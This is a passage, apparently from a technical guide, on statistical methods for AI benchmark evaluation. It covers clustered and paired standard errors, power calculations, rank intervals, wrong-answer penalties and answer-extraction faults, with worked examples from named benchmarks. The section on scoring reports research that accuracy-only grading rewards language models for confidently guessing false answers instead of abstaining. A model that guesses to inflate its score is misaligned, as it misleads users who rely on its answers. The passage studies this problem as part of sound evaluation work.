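Many benchmarks have several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If a system misunderstands the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong at once. The problem is the same as with repeated runs, and a clustered standard error deals with it by adding a term for the cases that belong together:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

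The sum runs over every ordered pair of different cases i and j in the same group. If cases in a group tend to be above or below average together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the cases are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

Miller calculated the standard error with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and clustering raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Its questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so it is worth computing whenever cases share a source.

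Clustered standard errors still rely on the central limit theorem, so they need a large number of groups rather than questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 10 to 300 questions, with the questions in groups of five. On the smaller benchmarks, neither the plain nor the clustered normal interval reached its stated coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues propose a hierarchical model, in which the system has an overall success rate θ and each group of questions has its own rate. The group rates are drawn from a Beta distribution centred on θ, and a second parameter, d, controls how tightly they cluster around it. The number of right answers in a group then follows a beta-binomial distribution. To get an interval, the evaluator draws many random pairs of θ and d from the prior, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed results, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values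 of θ. Bowyer and colleagues generated their clustered data from the same model, so real benchmarks would be a harder test, because their groups may not behave like draws from a Beta distribution.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the technical document behind NIST's summary, uses a related method called a generalized linear mixed model. Such a model gives each question a difficulty and each system an ability, and relates the odds of a right answer to both. In NIST's results for 22 language models on three benchmarks, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages and had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how the difficulties are distributed, which the model provides some ways to check.

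Evaluators can also use mixed models to decide whether to add more runs or more questions. NIST compares two tasks on which a set of AI models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On judging whether arguments were logically valid, their results varied less between questions and more between runs of the same question. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the score more for the logic task than for the table task, while extra questions would reduce it more for the table task.

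### Few runs and fixed budgets

Some claims concern reliability over many attempts, such as whether an agent would complete a task 60 times in a row. Estimating this directly from a few runs is unreliable. An agent with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in all of its first five runs 77% of the time. Using the observed success rate of 100% would then give a 100% chance of 60 successes in a row, when the real chance is about 5%.

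Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, reduce this error by pooling information across tasks. They model the success rates of all the tasks together as a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, and calculate the chance of 60 successes from the fitted mixture. The intervals come from the same fit and require no further runs. They took 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded runs per task, and compared estimates from five of the runs with those from all 80. The estimates covered both the chance of succeeding every time and a measure of succeeding at least once. On 30-task mathematics competitions, the average error fell from 12.9 points with the direct estimate to 4.8 with pooling. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, it fell from 13.7 to 1.4. Direct estimates were more accurate once the number of runs reached the number of attempts in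 the claim, so the method does not improve estimates of plain accuracy, which concerns a single attempt.

No statistical model can make up for a shortage of tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Tironi and colleagues' intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals for all 20 AI models contained the 80-run estimate, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intervals allow for a different set of problems, while the 80-run estimate came from the same 30.

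In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider how to allocate a fixed number of runs. Their main example is LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 880 tasks and five recorded runs of each, where they estimate the average over all 4,400 results from 1,100 of them. Their method takes one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. If the two runs of a task nearly always agree, the unused runs probably agree too, which justifies a narrow interval. Compared with choosing 1,100 results at random, the method gave narrower intervals in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

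These intervals cover benchmark accuracy on the fixed grid of 4,400 planned results. Extending them to new tasks would add uncertainty that no allocation of runs can remove. For a model that solves half the tasks and always gives the same result on each, all 4,400 results would still leave a margin of about ±3.3 points for new tasks of the same kind. The method's advantage over random selection also depends on runs that are consistent and use few resources. When each planned result could take up to two complete agent attempts, the method gave narrower intervals than random selection in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

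### A score of 60% on 92 pairs

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Each case is a pair of proposals, and the model has to identify the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60% on 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human experts is 77%.

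The right interval depends on how many separate results went into the 60%. Each model judged every pair four times, with the proposals in both orders and with the research question that prompted them either shown or hidden. Counting all 368 judgements separately would give an interval of about 55% to 65%, well above chance. But Baig and colleagues averaged the four probabilities for each pair and counted a single verdict, so n is 92. The Wilson interval for 55 right out of 92 runs from 49.6% to 69.2%. In a blog post about the benchmark, Baig and colleagues likewise give a range of roughly ±10 points for each model and warn that this makes the models hard to compare.

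Half a point determines whether the interval includes 50%. A model earns half credit when it gives both proposals the same probability, so a reported 60% could mean 55 or 55.5 points. With 55.5, the lower end of the interval rises to 50.1%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, which fits the higher figure. The model also refused some queries. The evaluators filled those gaps with its answer to the same pair in the other order, its answer at a lower reasoning effort or, failing both, the answer of a different model, Opus 4.8. These substitutions affected 9 of the 184 combinations of pair and prompt version and could easily change whether the interval includes 50%.

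Even ±10 points is probably too narrow, because the 92 pairs are not independent. They come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, and one researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92. A model that misjudges a frequent proposal can get several pairs wrong. There are signs of this in the results for another model, Haiku 4.5, whose score of 56% dropped noticeably when Baig and colleagues removed the pairs with the most frequent proposals. The usual formula for clustered standard errors doesn't fit well, because each pair contains two proposals and so belongs to two overlapping groups. If the overlap made the standard error one and a half times as large, which is only a guess, Fable 5's interval would be about 45% to 75%.

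The human figure is uncertain too. It rests on 85 pairs, and the Wilson formula gives a range of about 67% to 85% without accounting for the shared proposals. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals were written for different research questions. For these, Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score separately, so the two scores could come from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

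Fable 5's 60% is also the highest of 19 scores, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. A model that guessed on every pair would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time. Among 19 models guessing independently, at least one would do so about half the time. The real models probably share some of their mistakes, which lowers that figure, but an interval calculated for Fable 5 alone doesn't account for the fact that it was singled out for having the highest score.

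## Comparing systems case by case

System A's Wilson interval runs from 63% to 86%. System B's, with 33 of 50 cases right, runs from 52% to 78%. The two overlap by 15 points, and the evidence here is more or less inconclusive. But many readers treat overlap as a tie, and this often leads them to miss a real difference.

### Why overlap is a poor test

What matters is whether the difference between the two scores could plausibly be zero. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

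SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

The standard error of the difference is always smaller than SE(A) + SE(B), because chance is unlikely to push one score far up and the other far down. Suppose each score has a margin of 10 points. The two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 20 points, but the margin on the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. A gap of 17 points would therefore look like a tie if you compared the error bars, although the interval for the difference excludes zero. Arawjo lists checking by eye whether error bars overlap among the common practices that don't establish which system is best.

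The standard errors for A and B are 6.0 and 6.7 points, so the standard error of their difference is 9.0. The unpaired 95% interval is 10 ± 18 points, or −8 to +28.

### Using the same cases for both systems

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different tests. In fact A and B attempted the same 50 cases, and if those cases happened to be easy, both scores rose together. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by subtracting the scores case by case. The difference dᵢ is +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right and 0 where they do equally well or badly. Its standard error has the same form as the one for a single score:

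SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

For the invented evaluation this gives 7.1 points, and the interval narrows to 10 ± 14. An unpaired comparison would need about 81 cases for the same precision.

Miller gives an equivalent formula that doesn't require the individual results:

SE(paired)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 r SE(A) SE(B)

Here r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across cases, which is 0.39 for A and B. Miller recommends publishing r along with the scores so that readers can calculate the paired interval without the case-by-case data. Systems usually agree somewhat on which questions are hard, so r tends to be positive, and pairing then narrows the interval without requiring more cases. If two systems succeeded on different cases, r would be negative, and the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one but more accurate.

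The earlier warnings about repeated runs and grouped cases also apply to differences. If each case has several runs, the evaluator averages each system's runs on a case before subtracting. If several cases share a passage, the evaluator uses the clustered formula with dᵢ in place of the score.

### The 13 cases that separate A from B

With right-or-wrong scores, the paired calculation needs only three numbers: the number of cases only A gets right (b = 9), the number only B gets right (c = 4), and the total (n = 50). Apart from a tiny correction for sample size, the standard error is then

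√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

A's 76% and B's 66% are not enough to work out b and c, because the same two scores could come from very different patterns of agreement. The strength of the evidence depends on the pattern.

| Pattern behind 76% and 66% | Only A right | Only B right | Paired margin | McNemar mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solves everything B solves | 5 | 0 | ±8 | 0.03 |
| The invented evaluation | 9 | 4 | ±14 | 0.18 |
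| As little agreement as possible | 17 | 12 | ±21 | 0.36 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one system does better than the other. If A and B were equally good, each of these 13 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 13 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads in 13 tosses is 1,093/8,192, or 0.133. Doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives the exact p-value, 0.267.

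The exact test is too cautious with small numbers, because the possible results come in large steps. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the split that actually occurred in each direction:

mid-p = 2 × P(X ≤ 4) − P(X = 4) = 0.267 − 0.087 = 0.18

In Python's SciPy library, this is `binomtest(4, 13).pvalue - binom.pmf(4, 13, 0.5)`. A split of 10 to 3 would have given 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so A would have needed to win 11 of the 13.

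The other 37 cases contain no information about which system is better, but they affect the estimate of how much better it is. If the 9-to-4 split had come from 500 cases, the p-value would still be 0.18, but A's lead would be 1 point, give or take 1.4.

For an interval on the size of the lead, Arawjo recommends a method that Bonett and Price published in 2012. It adds one imaginary case to each side of the disagreement, which keeps the interval from collapsing when b or c is zero. With p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval is

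p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2) )

For A and B, p₁ is 10/52 and p₂ is 5/52, so the interval is 9.6 ± 14.4 points, or about −5 to +24. The evaluation hasn't shown that A is better on new cases or that the two are about equal, since the interval includes both zero and a 20-point lead.

### Bonett–Price or Bayes

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. It assumes that each system has a hidden performance level on every case and is right when that level is above zero. The two systems' levels follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The evaluator draws 10,000 random combinations of the two success rates and ρ from the prior, weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed results, and reads the interval from the weighted differences between the success rates. In their simulations with 3 to 100 questions, the paired normal interval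 and the bootstrap fell well short of their stated coverage on small benchmarks, while the Bayesian intervals came close to it.

In September 2026, Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than this Bayesian method, and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also performed worse beyond about 125 cases. A likely reason is that more data rules out more of the random draws, so the interval depends on the few that remain.

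The two results conflict less than they appear to. As with single scores, Bowyer and colleagues drew the simulated success rates from their method's own prior. This improves the method's average coverage, but it can still fail for particular pairs of systems, and Arawjo looked for those failures. An evaluator has one pair of systems and doesn't know whether it is a difficult one, so worst-case coverage seems the better guide. That favors Bonett–Price, which is also easier to compute. The bootstrap again does badly. In Arawjo's tests, no version reached its stated coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 cases.

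The Bayesian approach has the advantage of giving a probability that A is better, which is often what a decision-maker wants. A simplified version needs only the 13 informative cases. If every value of A's true share of such cases was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is better is now about 91%. That may be enough for someone who has to choose between two equally priced systems.

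### How many cases to plan for

An evaluation of 50 cases was never likely to settle a 10-point difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. Miller's formula for the number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the true difference to be detected and V is the variance of the case-by-case differences. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the invented evaluation, V is 13/50 − 0.10² = 0.25, so detecting a 10-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 cases. Without pairing, V would be 0.41 and each system would need about 319.

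The formula also gives the smallest difference that a given number of cases has an 80% chance of detecting. With 50 cases, that difference is about 20 points. If A's true lead is 10 points, the chance of detecting it is only about 29%.

Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of cases needed. If a decision rule requires a gain of at least 5 points, the whole interval has to lie above 5. With a true lead of 10, δ is then 5, and the number of cases rises to about 785. Setting δ to the smallest difference that would matter is safer than using the lead seen in a pilot, because chance has often inflated the lead in a pilot that looks promising enough to follow up. An estimate of V from a pilot of 50 cases is also uncertain.

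In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' success rates but mistakenly uses V = 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. With a correlation of 0.5, V is 1/12 and the answer is about 730 questions. The example also assumes no variation between runs. For right-or-wrong scores from a single run, V in the same example is 5/12 and the answer is about 3,600 questions. Ten runs per question would reduce that to about 1,000.

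### Comparing many systems

Twenty systems make 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. Comparing combinations of models and prompts makes the problem worse. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 comparisons.

Holm's method limits the chance of reporting even one false difference to 5%. The evaluator sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose a third system, C, scores below both A and B, with a p-value of 0.012 against A and 0.030 against B. The smallest of the three p-values, 0.012, passes because it is below 0.05/3 = 0.017. The next, 0.030, fails because it is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, although it would have passed if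 it had been the only p-value tested. The evaluator can conclude only that A is better than C.

Holm's method works however the comparisons are related, but this generality makes it miss some real differences. Arawjo recommends two alternatives for p-values. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that some combinations of results are logically impossible. For example, if systems A and C differ, B cannot be equal to both. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated, and Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 cases.

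The intervals also need to be wider. Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of all being right. The Šidák correction achieves this by giving each of K intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/K). For three comparisons, that level is 98.3%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39 and the normal paired margin on A's lead over B from 14 points to 17. For all 190 pairs among twenty systems, the multiplier is about 3.6.

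An evaluator can make far fewer comparisons by fixing a narrower claim in advance. Showing that one named system beats each of 19 others takes 19 comparisons, rather than the 190 needed to compare every pair. It would not be legitimate to choose that system after seeing which one scored highest.

### Intervals for ranks

The same pairwise tests can give an interval for each system's rank on a leaderboard. Neuhof and Benjamini count how many systems are significantly better than a given system and how many are significantly worse. With M systems and rank 1 as the best, the interval runs from 1 plus the number significantly better to M minus the number significantly worse. In the example with C, the interval is 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B, and 2 to 3 for C.

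Rank intervals can have marginal or simultaneous coverage. Marginal coverage means that each interval, taken alone, has a 95% chance of containing that system's true rank. This is enough for a company checking the one system it already uses. Someone who picks the leader from the table needs simultaneous coverage, which means a 95% chance that all the intervals contain their systems' true ranks. This makes the intervals wider.

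Resampling the data and noting how each system's rank moves is a shortcut around the tests that can fail when systems are tied. In simulated leaderboards from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. A correct interval for a tied system has to include every rank it shares, and the bootstrap intervals often left some out. Intervals built from pairwise tests with Holm's method were correct at least 98% of the time in both situations. That is above their 95% target, so they are somewhat wider than they need to be.

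Some tools group systems into bands of statistical ties. This suits the results in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), where Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a software-engineering benchmark and four other systems scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a margin of a little over 6 points. If those are 95% margins, the unpaired margin on the difference between two systems is about 9 points. Fable 5 is clearly first, even after correcting for all ten pairwise comparisons, but the order of the other four could be due to chance. A paired analysis might separate some of them. Bands are harder to draw when ties form a chain, as they do with A, B and C. B is tied with both A and C, but A is better than C, so no set of separate bands describes the result correctly.

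Repeated runs of the same questions can reorder a leaderboard too. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of four 30-problem mathematics competitions. They compared rankings from a single run with the ranking from all 80, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Even with the best of 69 ranking methods, tau was only 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the competition, so roughly 13 to 21 of the 190 pairs of models were ordered differently from the 80-run ranking. That count doesn't include changes that a different choice of problems could cause.

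### When ranks change with the subject

A system's average rank may also hide large differences between kinds of case. In Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis of the 15 models on MMLU, the subject mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. This wasn't simply because they had 100 wordings and only 57 subjects, since the ranks were about as clear with 57 randomly chosen wordings as with all 100.

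In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. The models were statistically indistinguishable in abstract algebra but fell into several groups in high-school macroeconomics. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out the uninformative subjects and using part of the 5% error allowance for that selection, so that the final intervals stay valid. Filtering makes the remaining differences easier to see, but the ranking then describes only the subjects on which models differ, so a user who needs help with virology would learn nothing from it.

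They also tried ignoring accuracy differences below 2 points. Under this rule, the models' rank intervals overlapped even when every combination of question and wording counted as a separate observation. The huge number of observations had made it possible to detect differences that few users would notice.

Someone interested in a new subject would get more use from an interval that predicts a model's rank on it. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* builds this interval from the model's rank intervals on the subjects already tested. With 47 subjects, the method sorts the 47 upper ends and the 47 lower ends separately, and takes a value about a quarter of the way in from each extreme. Neuhof and Benjamini tested the resulting intervals on ten subjects they had held back, and coverage met the guaranteed level for every model, though that level was only 45%. A 90% guarantee would have required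 the most extreme ends among the 47 subjects, which would probably have made the intervals very wide for most models.

### A 20-point gap on the Remote Labor Index

Some differences between systems are large enough to be clear without a case-by-case comparison. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as product designs and animated videos, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 41.3%, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

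*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 240 projects, with 230 reserved for scoring. Anthropic's figures match whole numbers of projects out of 240, with 99 for Fable 5.2 and 51 for the better of the other two. The unpaired standard error is √( (0.4125 × 0.5875 + 0.2125 × 0.7875) / 240 ), or 4.1 points. The lead is therefore 20 ± 8 points, or 12 to 28. The interval would be almost the same with 230 projects, and correcting for all six pairs among the four models in the table widens the margin only to 11 points.

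Anthropic's table doesn't show which projects each model completed, so an outsider can't calculate the paired interval. In the worst case, the two models never succeeded on the same project. The counts would then be 99 to 51, with a margin of error just under 10 points, and the interval would still exclude zero. A gap this large would have been barely detectable with 40 projects.

Errors by the judges are harder to rule out. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the judges are with a model that succeeds far more often. Still, about 30 of Fable 5.2's 99 successes would have to be mistakes, with no mistakes in the other direction, before the unpaired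 interval included zero.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a much closer pair of scores from an earlier round on the same index: 8.33% for Opus 4.8 and 6.25% for GPT-5.5, or 20 projects against 15. The unpaired interval for the difference is 2.1 ± 4.6 points. Pairing would support the claim that Opus 4.8 is better only if Opus 4.8 completed every project that GPT-5.5 completed. The projects that only one system completed would then split 5 to 0, with a mid-p value of 0.03. If GPT-5.5 completed just one project that Opus 4.8 did not, the split would be 6 to 1 and the mid-p value 0.07.

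## Changing how answers are scored

A's lead over B depends on a scoring rule that counts an abstention as a wrong answer. A gave 12 wrong answers and never abstained, while B gave 5 wrong answers and abstained on 12 cases.

### The penalty at which B overtakes A

If each wrong answer loses p points, A scores 38 − 12p and B scores 33 − 5p. They tie when 7p = 5, so the reversal point (the value of a choice at which the conclusion flips) is a penalty of 5/7, or about 0.71.

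| Penalty per wrong answer | A | B | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 33 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 34 | 31.3 | 25% |
| 5/7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 42% |
| 1 | 26 | 28 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 75% |

A has 5 more right answers than B and 7 more wrong ones, so the reversal point is 5/7. If A had more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it would score higher under every penalty and there would be no reversal point.

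The penalty of 1/3 is the traditional correction for guessing on a test with four options per question. Someone who guesses at random gets, on average, one answer right for every three wrong, so losing a third of a point per error cancels the expected gain. A still leads under this correction, but the correction only removes the reward for random guessing and doesn't account for the harm errors cause. With a penalty of 1, where each wrong answer cancels a right one, B leads 28 to 26.

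Few users could say how many points, p, a wrong answer should lose, but asking them how sure a system should be before it answers is easier. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering scores better on average only when c is above p/(1 + p). The last column of the table gives this threshold, which is 5/12, or 42%, at the reversal point. On these results, A suits someone who would welcome an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and B suits someone who wants at least a 50% chance.

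The reversal point is exact for these 50 cases, but new cases could easily move it. At a penalty of 1, B's 2-point lead has a paired 95% margin of error of 11 to 14 points, depending on which cases B got wrong. At every penalty in the table, the interval for the difference includes zero, so either system could be ahead on new cases.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that accuracy scores help hallucinations persist. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering is worthwhile at any chance of being right, so even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by such scores, which favours models that guess. Nine of the ten widely used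 evaluations that the paper checked gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

The paper proposes putting a confidence target t in the question itself and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the threshold formula in reverse. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which is a slip.)

A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments and compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy, o4-mini leads by 4.6 points, but its error rate is 56 points higher. Unlike A's lead over B, its lead disappears under even a small penalty, with the order reversing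 once the penalty per wrong answer exceeds about 0.08. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives slightly different figures for the same comparison, which put the reversal point at about 0.04.

Applying a penalty to recorded answers assumes that the systems would have given the same answers had they known about it. Kalai and colleagues tested this by adding the scoring rule to the question. When the models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, an older model whose earlier lead had come from its readiness to guess.

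The same could be true of A and B. If B had to answer the 12 cases on which it abstained, it would need to get five right to match A. If A's prompt stated that errors lose a point, A might abstain on some of its 12 wrong answers and lose less than the formula implies. The 5/7 therefore describes two systems that weren't told how they would be scored. Finding out what they would do if told requires a new run. Neither version is correct in general. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so leaving it out is closer to ordinary use.

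The scoring rule can also determine whether a safeguard appears to help. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. This lowered accuracy in all four models, by 3 to 13 points. When the same recorded answers were scored with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguarded version scored higher in all four, by 7 to 23 points. Based on the rounded scores, the penalty at which the safeguarded version starts to score higher is roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the model. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguarded version scored higher at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because the researchers replaced the abstention step there with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers.

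No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. An evaluator who reports the reversal point doesn't have to choose one penalty for all users, because each reader can compare that point with the harm errors would do in their own work.

### Other ways to mark a multiple-choice test

Teachers have devised many alternatives to counting right answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied six of them to 31 language models, using questions from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 fields). The table gives the rank correlation between each scheme and plain accuracy on ARC, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. For a question with n options, the schemes work as follows.

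| Scheme | What the model does | Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded accuracy prompt | Picks an answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | Picks an answer or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence marking | Picks an answer and a confidence level | Low: 1 or 0. Medium: 2 or −2. High: 3 or −6 | 0.95 |
| Probability | Gives every option a probability | Higher the closer the probabilities are to the truth | 0.86 |
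| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | Falls with each extra attempt | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Lists options it thinks are wrong | Share of wrong options listed, or 0 if the right one is listed | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalty | Lists options it thinks are wrong | 1/(n − 1) per wrong option, −1 for the right one | 0.80 |

Confidence marking in effect lets the model choose from a set of penalties. By the same arithmetic as before, "medium" has a higher expected score than "low" when the chance of being right is above 67%, and "high" has the highest expected score above 80%.

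The first row is a control, because a new scheme needs new instructions, and these can reorder models even if the scoring stays the same. Rewording the accuracy prompt alone gave a correlation of 0.93 with the original ranking. Negative marking and confidence marking kept the ranking at least as close to the original, so there is no sign on ARC that they measure anything new. One reason is that most models rarely abstained on the easier benchmarks, so the penalty had little effect on the ranking. The other four schemes changed the ranking more than rewording did on all three benchmarks.

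On ARC, a handful of questions can move a model several places, because the top 15 models by accuracy all score between 96.5% and 98.1%. Scores on SuperGPQA are much further apart, but some models still change rank a lot. GPT-4.1 was 17th by accuracy but fourth under answer-until-correct scoring, because it was good at correcting itself once told it was wrong. GPT-5 came first under every scheme, so the claim that it is the best of these models on SuperGPQA is much safer than any claim about GPT-4.1's rank.

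Some of the shifts probably reflect formatting. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75.4% of the MMLU questions correctly but scored 0.002 out of 1 when asked for probabilities. The model probably didn't give its probabilities in the requested form, since bad judgement alone would hardly produce a score that low. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.3% for accuracy on ARC and 94.0% under negative marking. The same answers can never score higher under negative marking than for accuracy, so the change of prompt must have altered the answers or how well the scoring program could read them.

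The choice of scoring scheme depends on the claim being made. Answer-until-correct scoring agreed best with the rankings from users' votes on LLM Arena, which supports using it to predict popularity. However, on SuperGPQA it used about 28 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads) as plain accuracy did.

### When the scoring is wrong

Unlike a penalty, a program that fails to recognise a correct answer is simply a faulty measure, and the evaluator should repair it.

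The largest published repair of this kind was to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights. Its mathematics test had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to end each answer with a set sentence, shown in five worked examples. A program then extracted the answer, converted it to symbols and compared it with the stored solution. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports errors at all three steps. The program found no answer when a model put its result in a box, which is standard in mathematical typesetting. It couldn't convert matrices or intervals, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

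Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, re-evaluated all 3,751 models with a better program. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 points. The gain depended heavily on writing style, so it also changed the models' order. Scores for the DeepSeek family, which usually boxed its answers, almost tripled, and the top 20 in mathematics changed completely. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged several tests, the first four places stayed the same, while some models further down climbed 200 places or more.

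The old rule was once a deliberate choice. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed had earlier asked why that model's mathematics score was so low. The leaderboard team replied that the model had not followed the expected format, and that answers in another format did not count even when they were mathematically correct. That is defensible if the score is meant to measure following instructions and solving problems together, but it is an error if the score is taken to measure mathematics, as most people who read the leaderboard take it.

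B has only 5 wrong answers, so a repair program that changed all of them to right would bring B to 38, level with A. For B to move ahead, the evaluator would also have to find that some of A's answers were wrongly marked right, or that some of B's supposed abstentions were correct answers. Reading those responses takes an hour at most.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems by running ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all. They found 15 recurring faults. In the most extreme example, one benchmark cut off models' output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it was cut off before reaching an answer. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 points.

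Using different programs to extract answers changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3. Large changes usually occur because one program mishandles the way one model writes its answers, so they are easy to spot. A score near zero from a generally capable model is a good reason to read its raw responses. A shift of one or two points is harder to notice but can still decide a close comparison.

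Berriche and colleagues separate re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored responses, from re-generation, which produces new ones. Only re-scoring isolates the effect of the rule exactly. They also checked that none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test formatting, so they could treat formatting failures as errors without changing what the benchmarks measure.

Other differences were real choices about how to score. Two benchmarks had similar tasks but ranked the same ten models very differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for one pair of tasks and 0.24 for another. Ignoring ties, they agreed on the order of only about 62% to 65% of model pairs. Much of the disagreement arose because only one benchmark gave partial credit, or because the two treated alternative names for the same thing differently.

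When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with one standard set-up, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because each model had eight chances to move that far and some of the moves may be chance variation from new runs. The standard set-up also uses a language model to extract and judge answers, which is another source of error.

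### Subtracting the disagreement between reruns

New instructions for a judge change some outcomes, but a plain rerun would have changed many of them anyway.

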